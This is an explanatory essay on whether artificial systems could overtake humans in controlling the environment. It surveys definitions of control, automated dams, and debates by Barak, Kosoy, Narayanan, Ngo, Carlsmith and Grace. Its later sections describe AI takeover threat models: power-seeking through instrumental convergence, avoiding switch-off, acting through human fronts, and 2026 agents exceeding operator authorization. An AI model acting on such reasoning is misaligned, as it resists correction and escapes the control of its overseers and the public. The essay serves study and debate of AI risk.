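# Whether and when artificial systems could overtake humans in control of the biosphere and environment

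## What it would mean for machines to overtake humans

Humans now change the living Earth more than any other single species does. They clear forests, dam rivers, fish the oceans and burn fuel that alters the climate, and people often call them the planet's dominant species. Researchers in AI safety, Earth science and philosophy ask whether that position could pass to artificial systems, meaning built systems, above all artificial intelligence (AI) software together with the machines it runs on and directs. The terms need defining first, because those who answer yes and those who answer no often have different events in mind. Some are thinking of the total mass of concrete and steel, others of who decides when to open a dam's sluice gates, and others of a world arranged for ends that no human chose.

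The biosphere is all life on Earth, together with the air, water and soil it lives in and alters. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, also includes both the organisms and the space they occupy in the crust, oceans and atmosphere. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that includes only the organisms and so excludes the oxygen in the air. The wider definition suits a question about dominance better, because much of people's effect on other species comes through land, water and air.

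The choice of definition matters more for the technosphere. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, defines it as the interlinked network of the world's people and their technology, which forms a single physical system that consumes energy. His inventory includes transistors, farm soils, armies, legal treatises and most of the living human population. Galbraith and colleagues exclude people, other organisms and institutions, and count only the non-food things that people have made and still use. Under Haff's definition, it makes little sense to ask whether the technosphere has overtaken humanity, because humans are part of it; one can only ask about the balance between its parts. The narrower definition allows the comparison, but only with a stock of objects that is about half buildings by weight, and buildings cannot plan. Haff's definition better describes the whole, and "artificial system" can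 then name the part whose share might grow.

### Influence and control

Influence is the difference that an agent or a system makes to what happens, whether or not anyone intended it. Perhaps the largest example in the history of life is the unintended change that bacteria made to the atmosphere. Before 2.5 billion years ago, and possibly as early as 3.5 billion, certain bacteria began to split water for photosynthesis and give off oxygen as waste. The gas built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation. The increase was large, though estimates of it differ. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes a rise from a part per million or less to probably about 1% of the air. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* gives the new level as 1% of today's, which would be about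 0.2% of the air, and adds that the change probably killed off many organisms that could not cope with oxygen.

*An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) uses a computer model to examine why oxygen took so long to build up in the air after photosynthesis began producing it. In the model, while oxygen was scarce, it was soon lost in reactions with methane. Once oxygen production sufficiently exceeded the supply of material that consumed it, an ozone layer began to form. The ozone shielded the water vapour below from ultraviolet light, which slowed the reactions that used up oxygen. Oxygen then lasted about a thousand times longer and accumulated quickly. Oddly, an earlier start to oxygen production made the delay longer, because a shortage of phosphorus limited early growth.

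The bacteria that added oxygen to the air were not steering the atmosphere. None of them sensed how much oxygen the air held or adjusted its chemistry to bring the level nearer to a target. An observer could say that a bacterium aimed to stay alive, but the new atmosphere was a by-product of that aim and was lethal to many living things.

Much of the writing on AI warns that people may lose control but doesn't define the term. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, that is not a foregone conclusion. Someone who wishes for sunrise every morning does not control the sun, because it would rise anyway. Winning the lottery does not count as control either, because it depends on luck.

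Chin and colleagues separate the "entity", which sets the goal, from the "system", which the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company, a state or a loose community of researchers. They allow that it could also be an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, conscious or not. They name four requirements for being in control, and an office thermostat illustrates most of them.

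- Goal-setting: someone has to choose the target, say 20°C give or take two degrees, and be able to choose another when the old one no longer serves.
- A working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting: a thermometer reads the room, a rule compares the reading with the target, and the boiler fires or stays off.
- Requisite variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to counter the disturbances that a system meets. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, and so in practice does a strong boiler that somebody has locked at half power.
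- Aligned sub-goals, where the system has parts with goals of their own. A thermostat has none, so Chin and colleagues turn to a delivery company, whose drivers have to aim at arriving on time but may otherwise want what they like.

The thermostat keeps one room's temperature steady and changes very little else on Earth. Strictly, the person who set it to 20°C controls the temperature, using the thermostat to do so. The bacteria influenced almost every later ecosystem without controlling any of them.

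Control in this sense also comes in levels, and whoever has it at a high level can give up the lower ones. The delivery company does not steer its trucks, and would gain nothing by doing so. Chin and colleagues argue that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts. They leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so their definition alone doesn't settle whether humanity controls the biosphere. The answer depends on the goal, and might be yes for growing enough grain and no for holding the climate steady.

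### Power without human parts

A system can have great influence, or be used for very precise control, and still fall apart soon after people stop maintaining it. Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI risk, distinguishes powerful systems by whether they would keep their power if the people who make them work were removed. He calls a system powerful when small changes to its design would have much larger effects on the future of life on the planet, which is true of finance, government and justice.

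Without judges, lawyers and administrators, a court would stop working immediately. If someone filed a lawsuit, nobody would serve a summons on the other side. Google's search engine is a harder case because it answers individual queries without human help. But people maintain the software, data centres, power generators and internet routers it needs, and those people depend on others in turn. The search engine therefore ultimately depends on a huge number of humans.

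The Mars rover Curiosity has some independence, because it can perform a few basic functions unaided, but it has no power of its own. It affects the future only through the people who collect and distribute its data. Flint puts the Clock of the Long Now in the same class. Its designers mean it to keep time without human help, but it would matter only because people looked at it and talked about it.

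Flint knew of no human-made system that had power and could operate without people, but he thought AI might provide the first. He also argued that this would matter even if machines had no aims, because engineers can improve hardware and software by trial and error, which they cannot yet do with human minds. A powerful system without human parts could therefore be improved at every level, and its power could grow within years or decades.

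The test measures whether a system depends on people, not who directs it. Flint points out that the people inside a system generally cannot redirect it or shut it down, and that its actions need not serve their interests. A system could therefore fail his test and still override what most people want, or pass it and still do exactly what its owners asked. The oxygen-producing bacteria would pass easily if someone had built them. The test also needs a time span, because a machine that keeps its power for one night without staff may not keep it for thirty years.

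### Three kinds of overtaking

Artificial systems would overtake humans when they shape the environment more than humans do. This could mean that they have a larger environmental footprint, that they make more of the decisions affecting the environment, or that their goals prevail over human goals.

Footprint consists of physical quantities: mass, energy use, earth moved and land covered. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that the things people have built and still use weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry mass of all living organisms. Vehicles, vessels and machinery make up less than 2% of that total but still weigh about as much as all the animals on Earth. The technosphere converts energy at about 20 terawatts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 0.8 terawatts, one twenty-fifth as much. Machines already far exceed human muscle if each effect is credited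 to the thing that physically produces it. If effects are instead credited to whoever directs the machine, the hole an excavator digs counts toward the footprint of the driver and the driver's employer, and machines have barely begun to overtake humans by this measure. Crediting the director seems more informative, but the answer then depends on who is making the decisions.

Overtaking by decisions concerns the share of consequential choices about land, water, energy and other species that software makes without a person choosing. Simply counting decisions would be misleading, because a controller that checks a valve every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, more than a water minister is likely to make in a year, and most of them are to leave the valve alone. The choices need to be weighted by their consequences, and people will disagree about the weights.

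Overtaking by goals is closest to control as Chin and colleagues define it. As long as people and their software work towards the same river level, nobody can tell whose goal is prevailing. The evidence comes from conflicts, when people want a different outcome from the one the system is producing and either can or cannot still get it.

These events could happen decades apart and in any order. A country might let machines run its reservoirs, harvesters and power grid while its citizens kept the authority to change the targets. Machines would then be making decisions in pursuit of human goals. An AI system with very little hardware of its own might instead persuade or pay people to act on its goals. Its goals would then prevail first, while people still did the work and formally gave the orders. The machines' footprint could also grow for a long time without machines taking over either decisions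 or goals. Human goals could also stop prevailing without any machine's goals replacing them.

### A dam run by software

At the Maeslant Barrier, a movable dam across the shipping channel to Rotterdam, software has already taken over one decision from people, namely when to shut the gates. According to the trade news site Dutch Water Sector, a computer predicts the sea level from wind speed, wind direction and tides, and starts the closing procedure if the predicted surge is too high. *Maeslant Barrier*, by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that runs it, gives the trigger as a predicted level of more than 3 metres above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. In principle nobody has to intervene, and the Netherlands Water Partnership reported that the barrier closed fully automatically during storm Pia, on the night of 21 December 2023.

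If the software disappeared, the gates would remain, and people would still want to keep Rotterdam dry, as they always have. They would have to read the forecasts and give the order themselves, perhaps more slowly and with more mistakes.

If the operators disappear instead, the barrier might well close correctly in the next storm, but it would eventually stop working, so it fails Flint's test. Rijkswaterstaat calculates the risk that the gates will fail to close, and tests, inspects, repairs and replaces parts accordingly. A team also stands by whenever flooding threatens. Without that work, the risk would rise as parts wore out, until the gates failed to close during a surge.

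Removing the owners would have the least visible effect. The software would keep running and the mechanics would keep making repairs, but nobody would have the authority to change the settings. The gates would still close at a predicted 3 metres. Rijkswaterstaat lowered that level to 2.6 metres for storm Eleanor in 2018, but no one could now make such a change, even if the sea rose or the port moved. The barrier would keep its influence and continue to serve a goal that no one could reset, so on Chin and colleagues' account nobody would be in control of it. No machine would have overtaken anybody by goals either, because that would require the software to change the closing level for an end that no owner had chosen, and to keep it there when the owners tried to change it back.

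Control can also fail with the owners, staff and software in place. At Taum Sauk in Missouri, the power company Ameren pumped water into a mountain reservoir every night with no one on site to watch for overfilling, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. Employees said that the company filled it as high as possible because every foot of water meant profitable electricity. On 14 December 2005, sensors that had been wrongly placed or programmed failed to show that the reservoir was full, and the last pump kept running until water had been pouring over the top for six or seven minutes. The dam collapsed, and the flood wrecked most of a state park and injured five people. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* gives a peak flow of about 8,200 cubic metres a second. The pumping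 served Ameren's goal and the automatic equipment made the decision, but the sensing stage of the control loop had failed. Ameren lost control of the reservoir without any machine gaining it, even though the installation affected the valley more in those minutes than on any night when it worked.

There are four competing views of the larger question. Some people expect humans to stay in control because they will still set the machines' goals and be able to change the machines or switch them off. Others expect AI systems to take control against human wishes, much as humans took it from other animals, once the systems are capable enough and have goals that conflict with human ones. A third group worries that people will hand over control step by step as firms and governments replace human workers and officials with AI. A fourth group thinks nobody controls the planet now. Haff, for example,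 regards the technosphere as effectively autonomous, and if so, machines would have no human control to take over.

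## The view that people will stay in control

Most people who expect humans to stay in control also expect AI to outperform humans at many tasks. They think this skill will mostly go into tools that people will use to run farms, reservoirs and power grids better than they do now. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue the case in detail in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept for the sake of argument that a future AI will far outperform all of today's humans in many fields, and that somebody may build one that can carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that it would defeat people who had good AI tools of their own.

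### Returns to planning further ahead

The argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. In Barak and Edelman's sense, an engineer designing a bridge has a short-term goal, even if the bridge will stand for a century, because others can test the design before anyone builds it. Picking shares to do well next week is also short-term. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. An AI with only short-term goals may still act in the world, for instance by driving a car.

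They say two things must be true for an AI to take control. Someone must build a powerful AI with long-term goals, and in several important fields the only powerful AIs must be ones with long-term goals. The second condition is needed because the AI would face people using AIs of the same period that have short-term goals, and those people would be much harder to beat than the people of 2022. Most of the essay argues against the second condition.

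The argument begins with the claim that a detailed model adds less the further ahead it predicts, until it does no better than a simple rule. An advanced weather model easily beats the seasonal average for tomorrow, but has little or no advantage for a day several months off. Suppose a reservoir manager competes with a far more capable AI. The AI would predict tomorrow's inflow better because it could take in every rain gauge and satellite image upstream. For a particular day twelve years from now, both would rely on the historical record and the long-run trend, and the manager's guess would be about as good. Barak later described the future as having a predictable part, which fairly simple models capture, and a chaotic part, which is noise to any planner. If so, extra intelligence brings less and less benefit as plans get longer.

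Barak and Edelman cite results from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the cognitive part, heads of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak support, because lawyers and judges, at 0.9, scored barely higher than the heads of large firms. Boards may also choose executives for their charisma or contacts, which would lower the average test score even if more intelligence helped at every level. One reader also objected to how they sort jobs, since mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades while many company heads think about the next quarter.

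Barak and Edelman then compare whole systems by imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. Both firms get the large gains from AI engineering, so the all-AI firm has an extra advantage only in the chief executive's role, where the returns to intelligence are lowest. If an AI adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to win market share, a person could check the reasoning. But an AI chief executive's best strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow it on trust, and Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do so or that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world.

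Chess is a difficult example for their view. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could consistently beat an engine playing alone. But they acknowledge in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. They can answer that chess, unlike business or politics, has fixed rules and no hidden events, but their argument then depends on how much of the world resembles chess.

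The remaining steps concern how developers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, a system would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. A system learning to manage a real fishery could not start over after each failure, as a chess program can. Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful systems to learn from short-term objectives, and saw no reason why such training would consistently give them long-term goals. They added that engineers might extract useful short-term modules from a long-term AI, and that people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves.

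The training argument is now more dated than the others. AI companies routinely use reinforcement learning on their leading models, and the length of the tasks those models can complete has grown quickly. Researchers still measure that length in hours, though, while a corporate strategy takes years.

### Vanessa Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (making AI systems' goals match people's), challenged the essay soon after it appeared, and Barak replied.

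She thought they had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems whose states stay within bounds settle into a fixed statistical pattern wherever they start, so an average eventually becomes the best forecast. She argued that economies have not settled in this way, because people keep acquiring resources and inventing technologies, with no foreseeable limit on the relevant scale. An early advantage might therefore compound instead of fading.

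Barak answered that this kind of growth is predictable and that a relatively simple model captures it. He said noise affects complicated rules more than simple ones, so simple rules do better over long periods. He pointed to theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a single answer. Kosoy said she would look into the theorems but found the claim suspect unless he made it more rigorous. In her view, many processes run at different speeds, and the fast ones settle and set the conditions for the slower ones. A planner could start from the slowest process and work back to what to do today.

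Climate policy gives some support to both views. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day in 2080, but more carbon dioxide reliably raises the average temperature, so long-range planning is possible and can be based on a simple model.

They also disagreed about whether a group of people with tools could match a single, larger AI. Barak granted that a person with ten times the memory and speed could do more, but said that short-term AI would give everybody more memory and speed. Kosoy accepted this only if a person with short-term AI is equivalent to a person with more memory and speed, and she doubted that this would be true of any short-term AI that people could easily specify. An AI may grow by adding computers, whereas a group of people has to divide up a problem and explain the pieces to one another.

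Specifying the task was also hard. Barak suggested hacking as a well-defined task, because experts catalogue and score security flaws. He added that attackers and defenders would both have AI. Kosoy replied that she was concerned with specification rather than the balance between attack and defence. She said that stating exactly what a large program should do can take enormous effort, and that a proof that the program does it is worthless if an attacker exploits a hardware flaw the proof assumed didn't exist. She asked how anyone would verify that defences against a biological threat were foolproof. Barak's answer about attack and defence did not address this.

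Barak doubted that any leadership talent works everywhere, since Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple and failed at NeXT. He also thought people would distrust an AI leader unless it were better by a huge margin. Kosoy thought the margin could be huge, because she saw no reason evolution would have brought humans close to the best possible performance. She added that an AI could work through a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer for the wealth and status. Barak's last reply addressed neither point, but it did return to her suggestion that training for short-term success might produce long-term goals by accident, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that want many other things. He called this a very interesting technical question. They could not agree on how to define a long-term strategy, which any test would require.

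AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives what seems a fair assessment of the original argument: the gap in skill between AI and humans may be smaller than people expect, but nothing shows that it is close to zero. Humans already play noughts and crosses perfectly, are far from perfect at chess, and could not plan several bounces ahead in pinball with any amount of intelligence. It is hard to know which of these games a given task resembles. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos alone would rule out human planners too. The argument counts against AI only if people have already found most of the world's regularities.

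Steering a system takes less long-range prediction when people can correct course repeatedly. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust what they do each day. Repeated correction helps people with short-term tools, but it would help a hostile AI just as much. Such an AI might skip an elaborate plan and do something simple where it had a large advantage, such as breaking into computers. The case against an AI using a master plan that no human could follow is therefore stronger than the case against AI taking control at all.

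### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", but their argument relies more on institutions than on chaos. They divide "intelligence" into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, roughly how much it can change in the world. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their view, people and organisations will hold most of the control, and a growing share of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the main dispute is over whether more capable AI inevitably becomes more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think it gains power only as far as institutions, incentives and rules allow.

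Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of electrification did in factories. His slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish new methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build on them, such as code editors. Individuals then try the products, and organisations and laws adapt last.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the slow timetable with evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. The ChatGPT figure supports their case less than it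 appears to, because they also report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once a company removed a barrier to adoption by changing a default setting, so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically.

Radiology is a better example for those who expect people to stay in control. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a claim he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and according to Prospect it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

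Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, objected that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting accuracy because evolution never selected for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, including AI, and that trained teams already forecast almost as accurately as possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) contends that events have falsified both predictions or soon will.

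Alexander's longer critique for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control AI adequately without giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think such control is possible without any scientific breakthrough. They also hold that an AI improving its own design would still face external limits, such as regulation. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself repeatedly.

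Other critics doubt that the view is as reassuring as the word "normal" suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself imagines AI taking over most decisions from Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. That is close to the AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman thought unlikely to succeed. Much of the dispute about control would then be about whether a person in Cook's position could still overrule the software and would know when to.

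### AI as a tool of stewardship

Many sustainability scientists treat AI as a way for people to look after the planet better. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI as a research method in eight areas, including oceans, freshwater and cities, drawing on more than 8,500 publications. It groups the uses of AI into collecting or generating data, predicting, and assisting decisions. These match the sensing and deciding stages of a control loop, while people still choose the goals. The report describes human stewardship as key to the resilience of ecosystems. It also calls responsible use of AI in this research an urgent necessity, a claim readers may want to weigh knowing that Google DeepMind funded the workshop and research assistance and employs two of the authors.

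The same report warns of biased models, unequal access, toxic waste from discarded processors, and data centres that use water where it is already scarce. Galaz and colleagues think it is still unclear whether AI will raise or lower emissions in the long run.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that current methods suit only some environmental problems. Turning a wind farm's turbines to capture the most energy is a "tame" problem, with a clear objective and a measurable result. Conserving wildlife is a "wicked" problem because people disagree about the aim and each intervention changes the system. For example, monitoring animals with AI can alter how people use the land and how officials enforce the rules. Kosoy's doubt about specifying short-term tasks applies with some force here, because the people giving the instructions may not agree on what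 counts as success.

Self-driving cars show how a tool can work as intended and still raise emissions. In figures that Pérez-Ortiz cites, autonomy cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, but easier travel leads households to travel 2% to 47% more. Once manufacturing, extra use and new infrastructure are included, autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric vehicles with human drivers. Passengers would still choose their trips, and the software would drive as its makers intended. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people would control the cars but not the emissions.

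Pérez-Ortiz makes the broader claim that AI optimised without regard to such side effects is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She presents this as a claim that evidence could refute, and one estimate about cars is not enough to establish it. She also cites an analysis of a computer model of the world in which six of 21 proposed policies accounted for most of the improvement in well-being. This gives some support to Barak's belief in simple long-run models, and it suggests that finding the few most effective policies may matter more than optimising everything.

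In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) trace similar risks to concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and opacity. They draw on a literature review and six interviews, which they treat as illustrations. They want governments to require assessments before a model's release and independent checks on companies' environmental figures. They also want worldwide rules that treat AI as infrastructure with planetary consequences, and wider participation in its development. These proposals would work only if governments could still refuse a release or stop a deployment.

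### What the view assumes

People can stay in control of the environment only if their tools are good enough. This is most plausible where outcomes follow slow, simple trends and people have time to respond. It is less plausible where the outcome depends on speed, or where nobody can state the goal well enough for a tool to pursue it.

To stay in control, people also have to keep the authority to change goals and reject advice. Barak and Edelman define their AI adviser as one that leaves the decision to a person, but a manager who has stopped questioning the adviser may have only formal authority. To preserve real authority, an institution would need staff who can judge the advice and a way to operate when they reject it.

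Adoption has to be slow enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them, and the damage has to be reversible. If a fisheries agency finds after three seasons that its software has been overestimating a stock, it can lower the quota, and the stock can recover if enough fish are left to breed.

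## The view that AI systems would take control, as humans did from other animals

A fisheries agency can correct its software partly because the software does not resist. People who expect AI systems to take control think that more capable systems would resist correction, and that humans would lose to them much as other animals have lost to humans.

The best-known form of this comparison comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and the passage also appears in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. About ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. *The Selfish Machine?*, by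 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted as early as 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

### The argument step by step

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Together with AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, which supplies the first step, it runs as follows:

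1. Humans control the world more than any other species does, mainly because they are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those systems will act on their own in pursuit of large, long-term goals.
4. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
5. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future through better technology, planning and coordination.

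Ngo judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build such systems and least confident that the systems will have large, long-term goals. He concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on human psychology, but he sees no clear way to avoid this, because humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. If he is right about humans, a highly intelligent system without that drive might leave people in charge.

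Machines could probably exceed human intelligence. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's processor completes about two billion cycles a second. This difference makes it unlikely that the human brain is near a physical limit, though it is a poor guide to how fast a machine would think, since one processor cycle accomplishes very little. The claim about why humans dominate needs more checking, and there is some historical evidence on it.

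### Fire, hunting, farming and industry

People began using fire about a million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life’s Quest for Energy*. Every other animal lives on the energy it can digest. Fire gave early humans a much larger supply from outside their bodies, which they used to keep warm, frighten off predators and clear land for hunting. Cooking also did some of the work of chewing and digestion, which probably helped larger brains to evolve. If so, cooking, which people learned from one another, was partly a cause of human intelligence as well as a result of it.

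The loss of large mammals came much later. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, count more than 150 genera of animals heavier than 44 kilograms living on the continents 50,000 years ago. At least 97 had disappeared by 10,000 years ago, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Large animals breed slowly, so a population can die out even if hunters kill only a few more each year than are born. Barnosky and colleagues conclude that people contributed to the extinctions on some continents, but that hunting alone does not explain them everywhere, because the climate was also changing. Presumably no hunter was aiming to end a genus, so people had influence on a continental scale without having control.

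Farming began around 11,000 years ago, when the climate became milder and more stable and seed-bearing grasses spread as the ice retreated. People in several separate regions took it up within a few thousand years of one another. A sudden improvement in the brain is unlikely to have happened in all those places at once, so the new climate and people's existing knowledge of plants explain the timing better. Farming also gave people control in the strict sense, at least over their fields. A farmer chooses what should grow, watches what comes up and pulls out anything else.

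Industrialisation followed in the eighteenth century, when people began burning fossil fuels in large quantities. At first, most of the damage was local, such as smog and poisoned rivers. After the Second World War it became global, and greenhouse gases from human activity now trap more than 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface.

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and its early members had brains about as large as people have today. For most of that time, humans were one large animal among many. Intelligence may have been necessary for their later dominance, but it clearly was not enough. Similarly, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and AI Impacts gives the similar example of elephants and moths. Human dominance is also less complete than the gorilla comparison suggests. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry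 notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

### Individual intelligence or shared culture

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, explains human success by cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people copy from one another and improve over generations. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861 while relying on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people also ate. The local people prepared it in ways that probably removed most of its danger, but the explorers skipped steps whose purpose they could not have guessed, and the plant seems to have deprived them of vitamin B1. They were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked a recipe that had taken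 generations to develop.

Grace (2022) makes the same point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the inventions of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, shops and messaging systems that let millions of strangers cooperate.

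If individual intelligence explains human dominance, the danger from AI begins when one system becomes somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person. If shared culture explains it, that system alone would be more like Alice. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann. A machine twice as clever as von Neumann would not have built the bomb alone either.

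Unlike Stone Age humans, AI systems can start by reading much of what humanity has written down. The essay *Limits to Learning* explains that culture lets knowledge survive the death of the person who learned it. But people pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas an engineer can copy a trained AI model exactly. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at using shared knowledge and at coordinating. Some of that knowledge may be unavailable to AI systems, because people pick it up by working beside others or because it exists only in the layout of a factory.

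On the cultural account, a lone superhuman system is less worrying and a large population of connected systems is more so. The account also implies that people could withhold some of what an AI system would need to gain power. A person's power depends on whether others will employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights. It would be harder for an AI system that earns wages only for its owner and cannot hold property to gain power than for an equally intelligent human.

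### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to make the argument precise enough to quantify. He accepts the animal comparison only as a reason for caution. He points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They are also "strategically aware", which means that this model represents the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy.

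| What happens by 2070 | His probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
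| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five rows give 5.4%, which is closer to the chance that AI goals prevail over human ones, since the last row concerns only how bad that would be. The result is sensitive to every row, so doubling the third from 40% to 80% would double the total. Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable, and it is best read as a record of where he had the most doubt.

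The prediction that AI systems will seek power rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no interruptions, so a system that plans well may pursue these things whatever its final goal is. Russell's example is a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. Carlsmith argues that this distinguishes AI from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination, for example, spreads and is hard to remove, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. On off switches, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly argued that chimpanzees never switched humanity off because humans can anticipate a threat and plan around it, and that a superintelligent system could do so better.

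### Grace's objections and the replies

Grace doubts that a useful AI system would have the kind of goals this argument requires. The argument works best for a system that always does whatever would produce most of some outcome, because such a system has a reason to control anything that might help. An agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube could in theory settle on a world of red cubes, but they would still fight if there were not enough energy for both projects. Real systems need not behave like this. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as which way to walk in the hall. It would tidy the house reliably without ever looking for unusual ways to make it tidier. If fully single-minded systems tend to cause expensive surprises, buyers have a reason to prefer something more like the robot.

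She adds that the market would probably still favour more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the authorization that their operators had given them. These cases are evidence against the idea that commercial pressure alone will keep systems within their instructions. They do not show that any agent sought lasting power, or that it could have kept it once people intervened. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole path, and that whether a system seeks resources depends on its objective and the limits on it.

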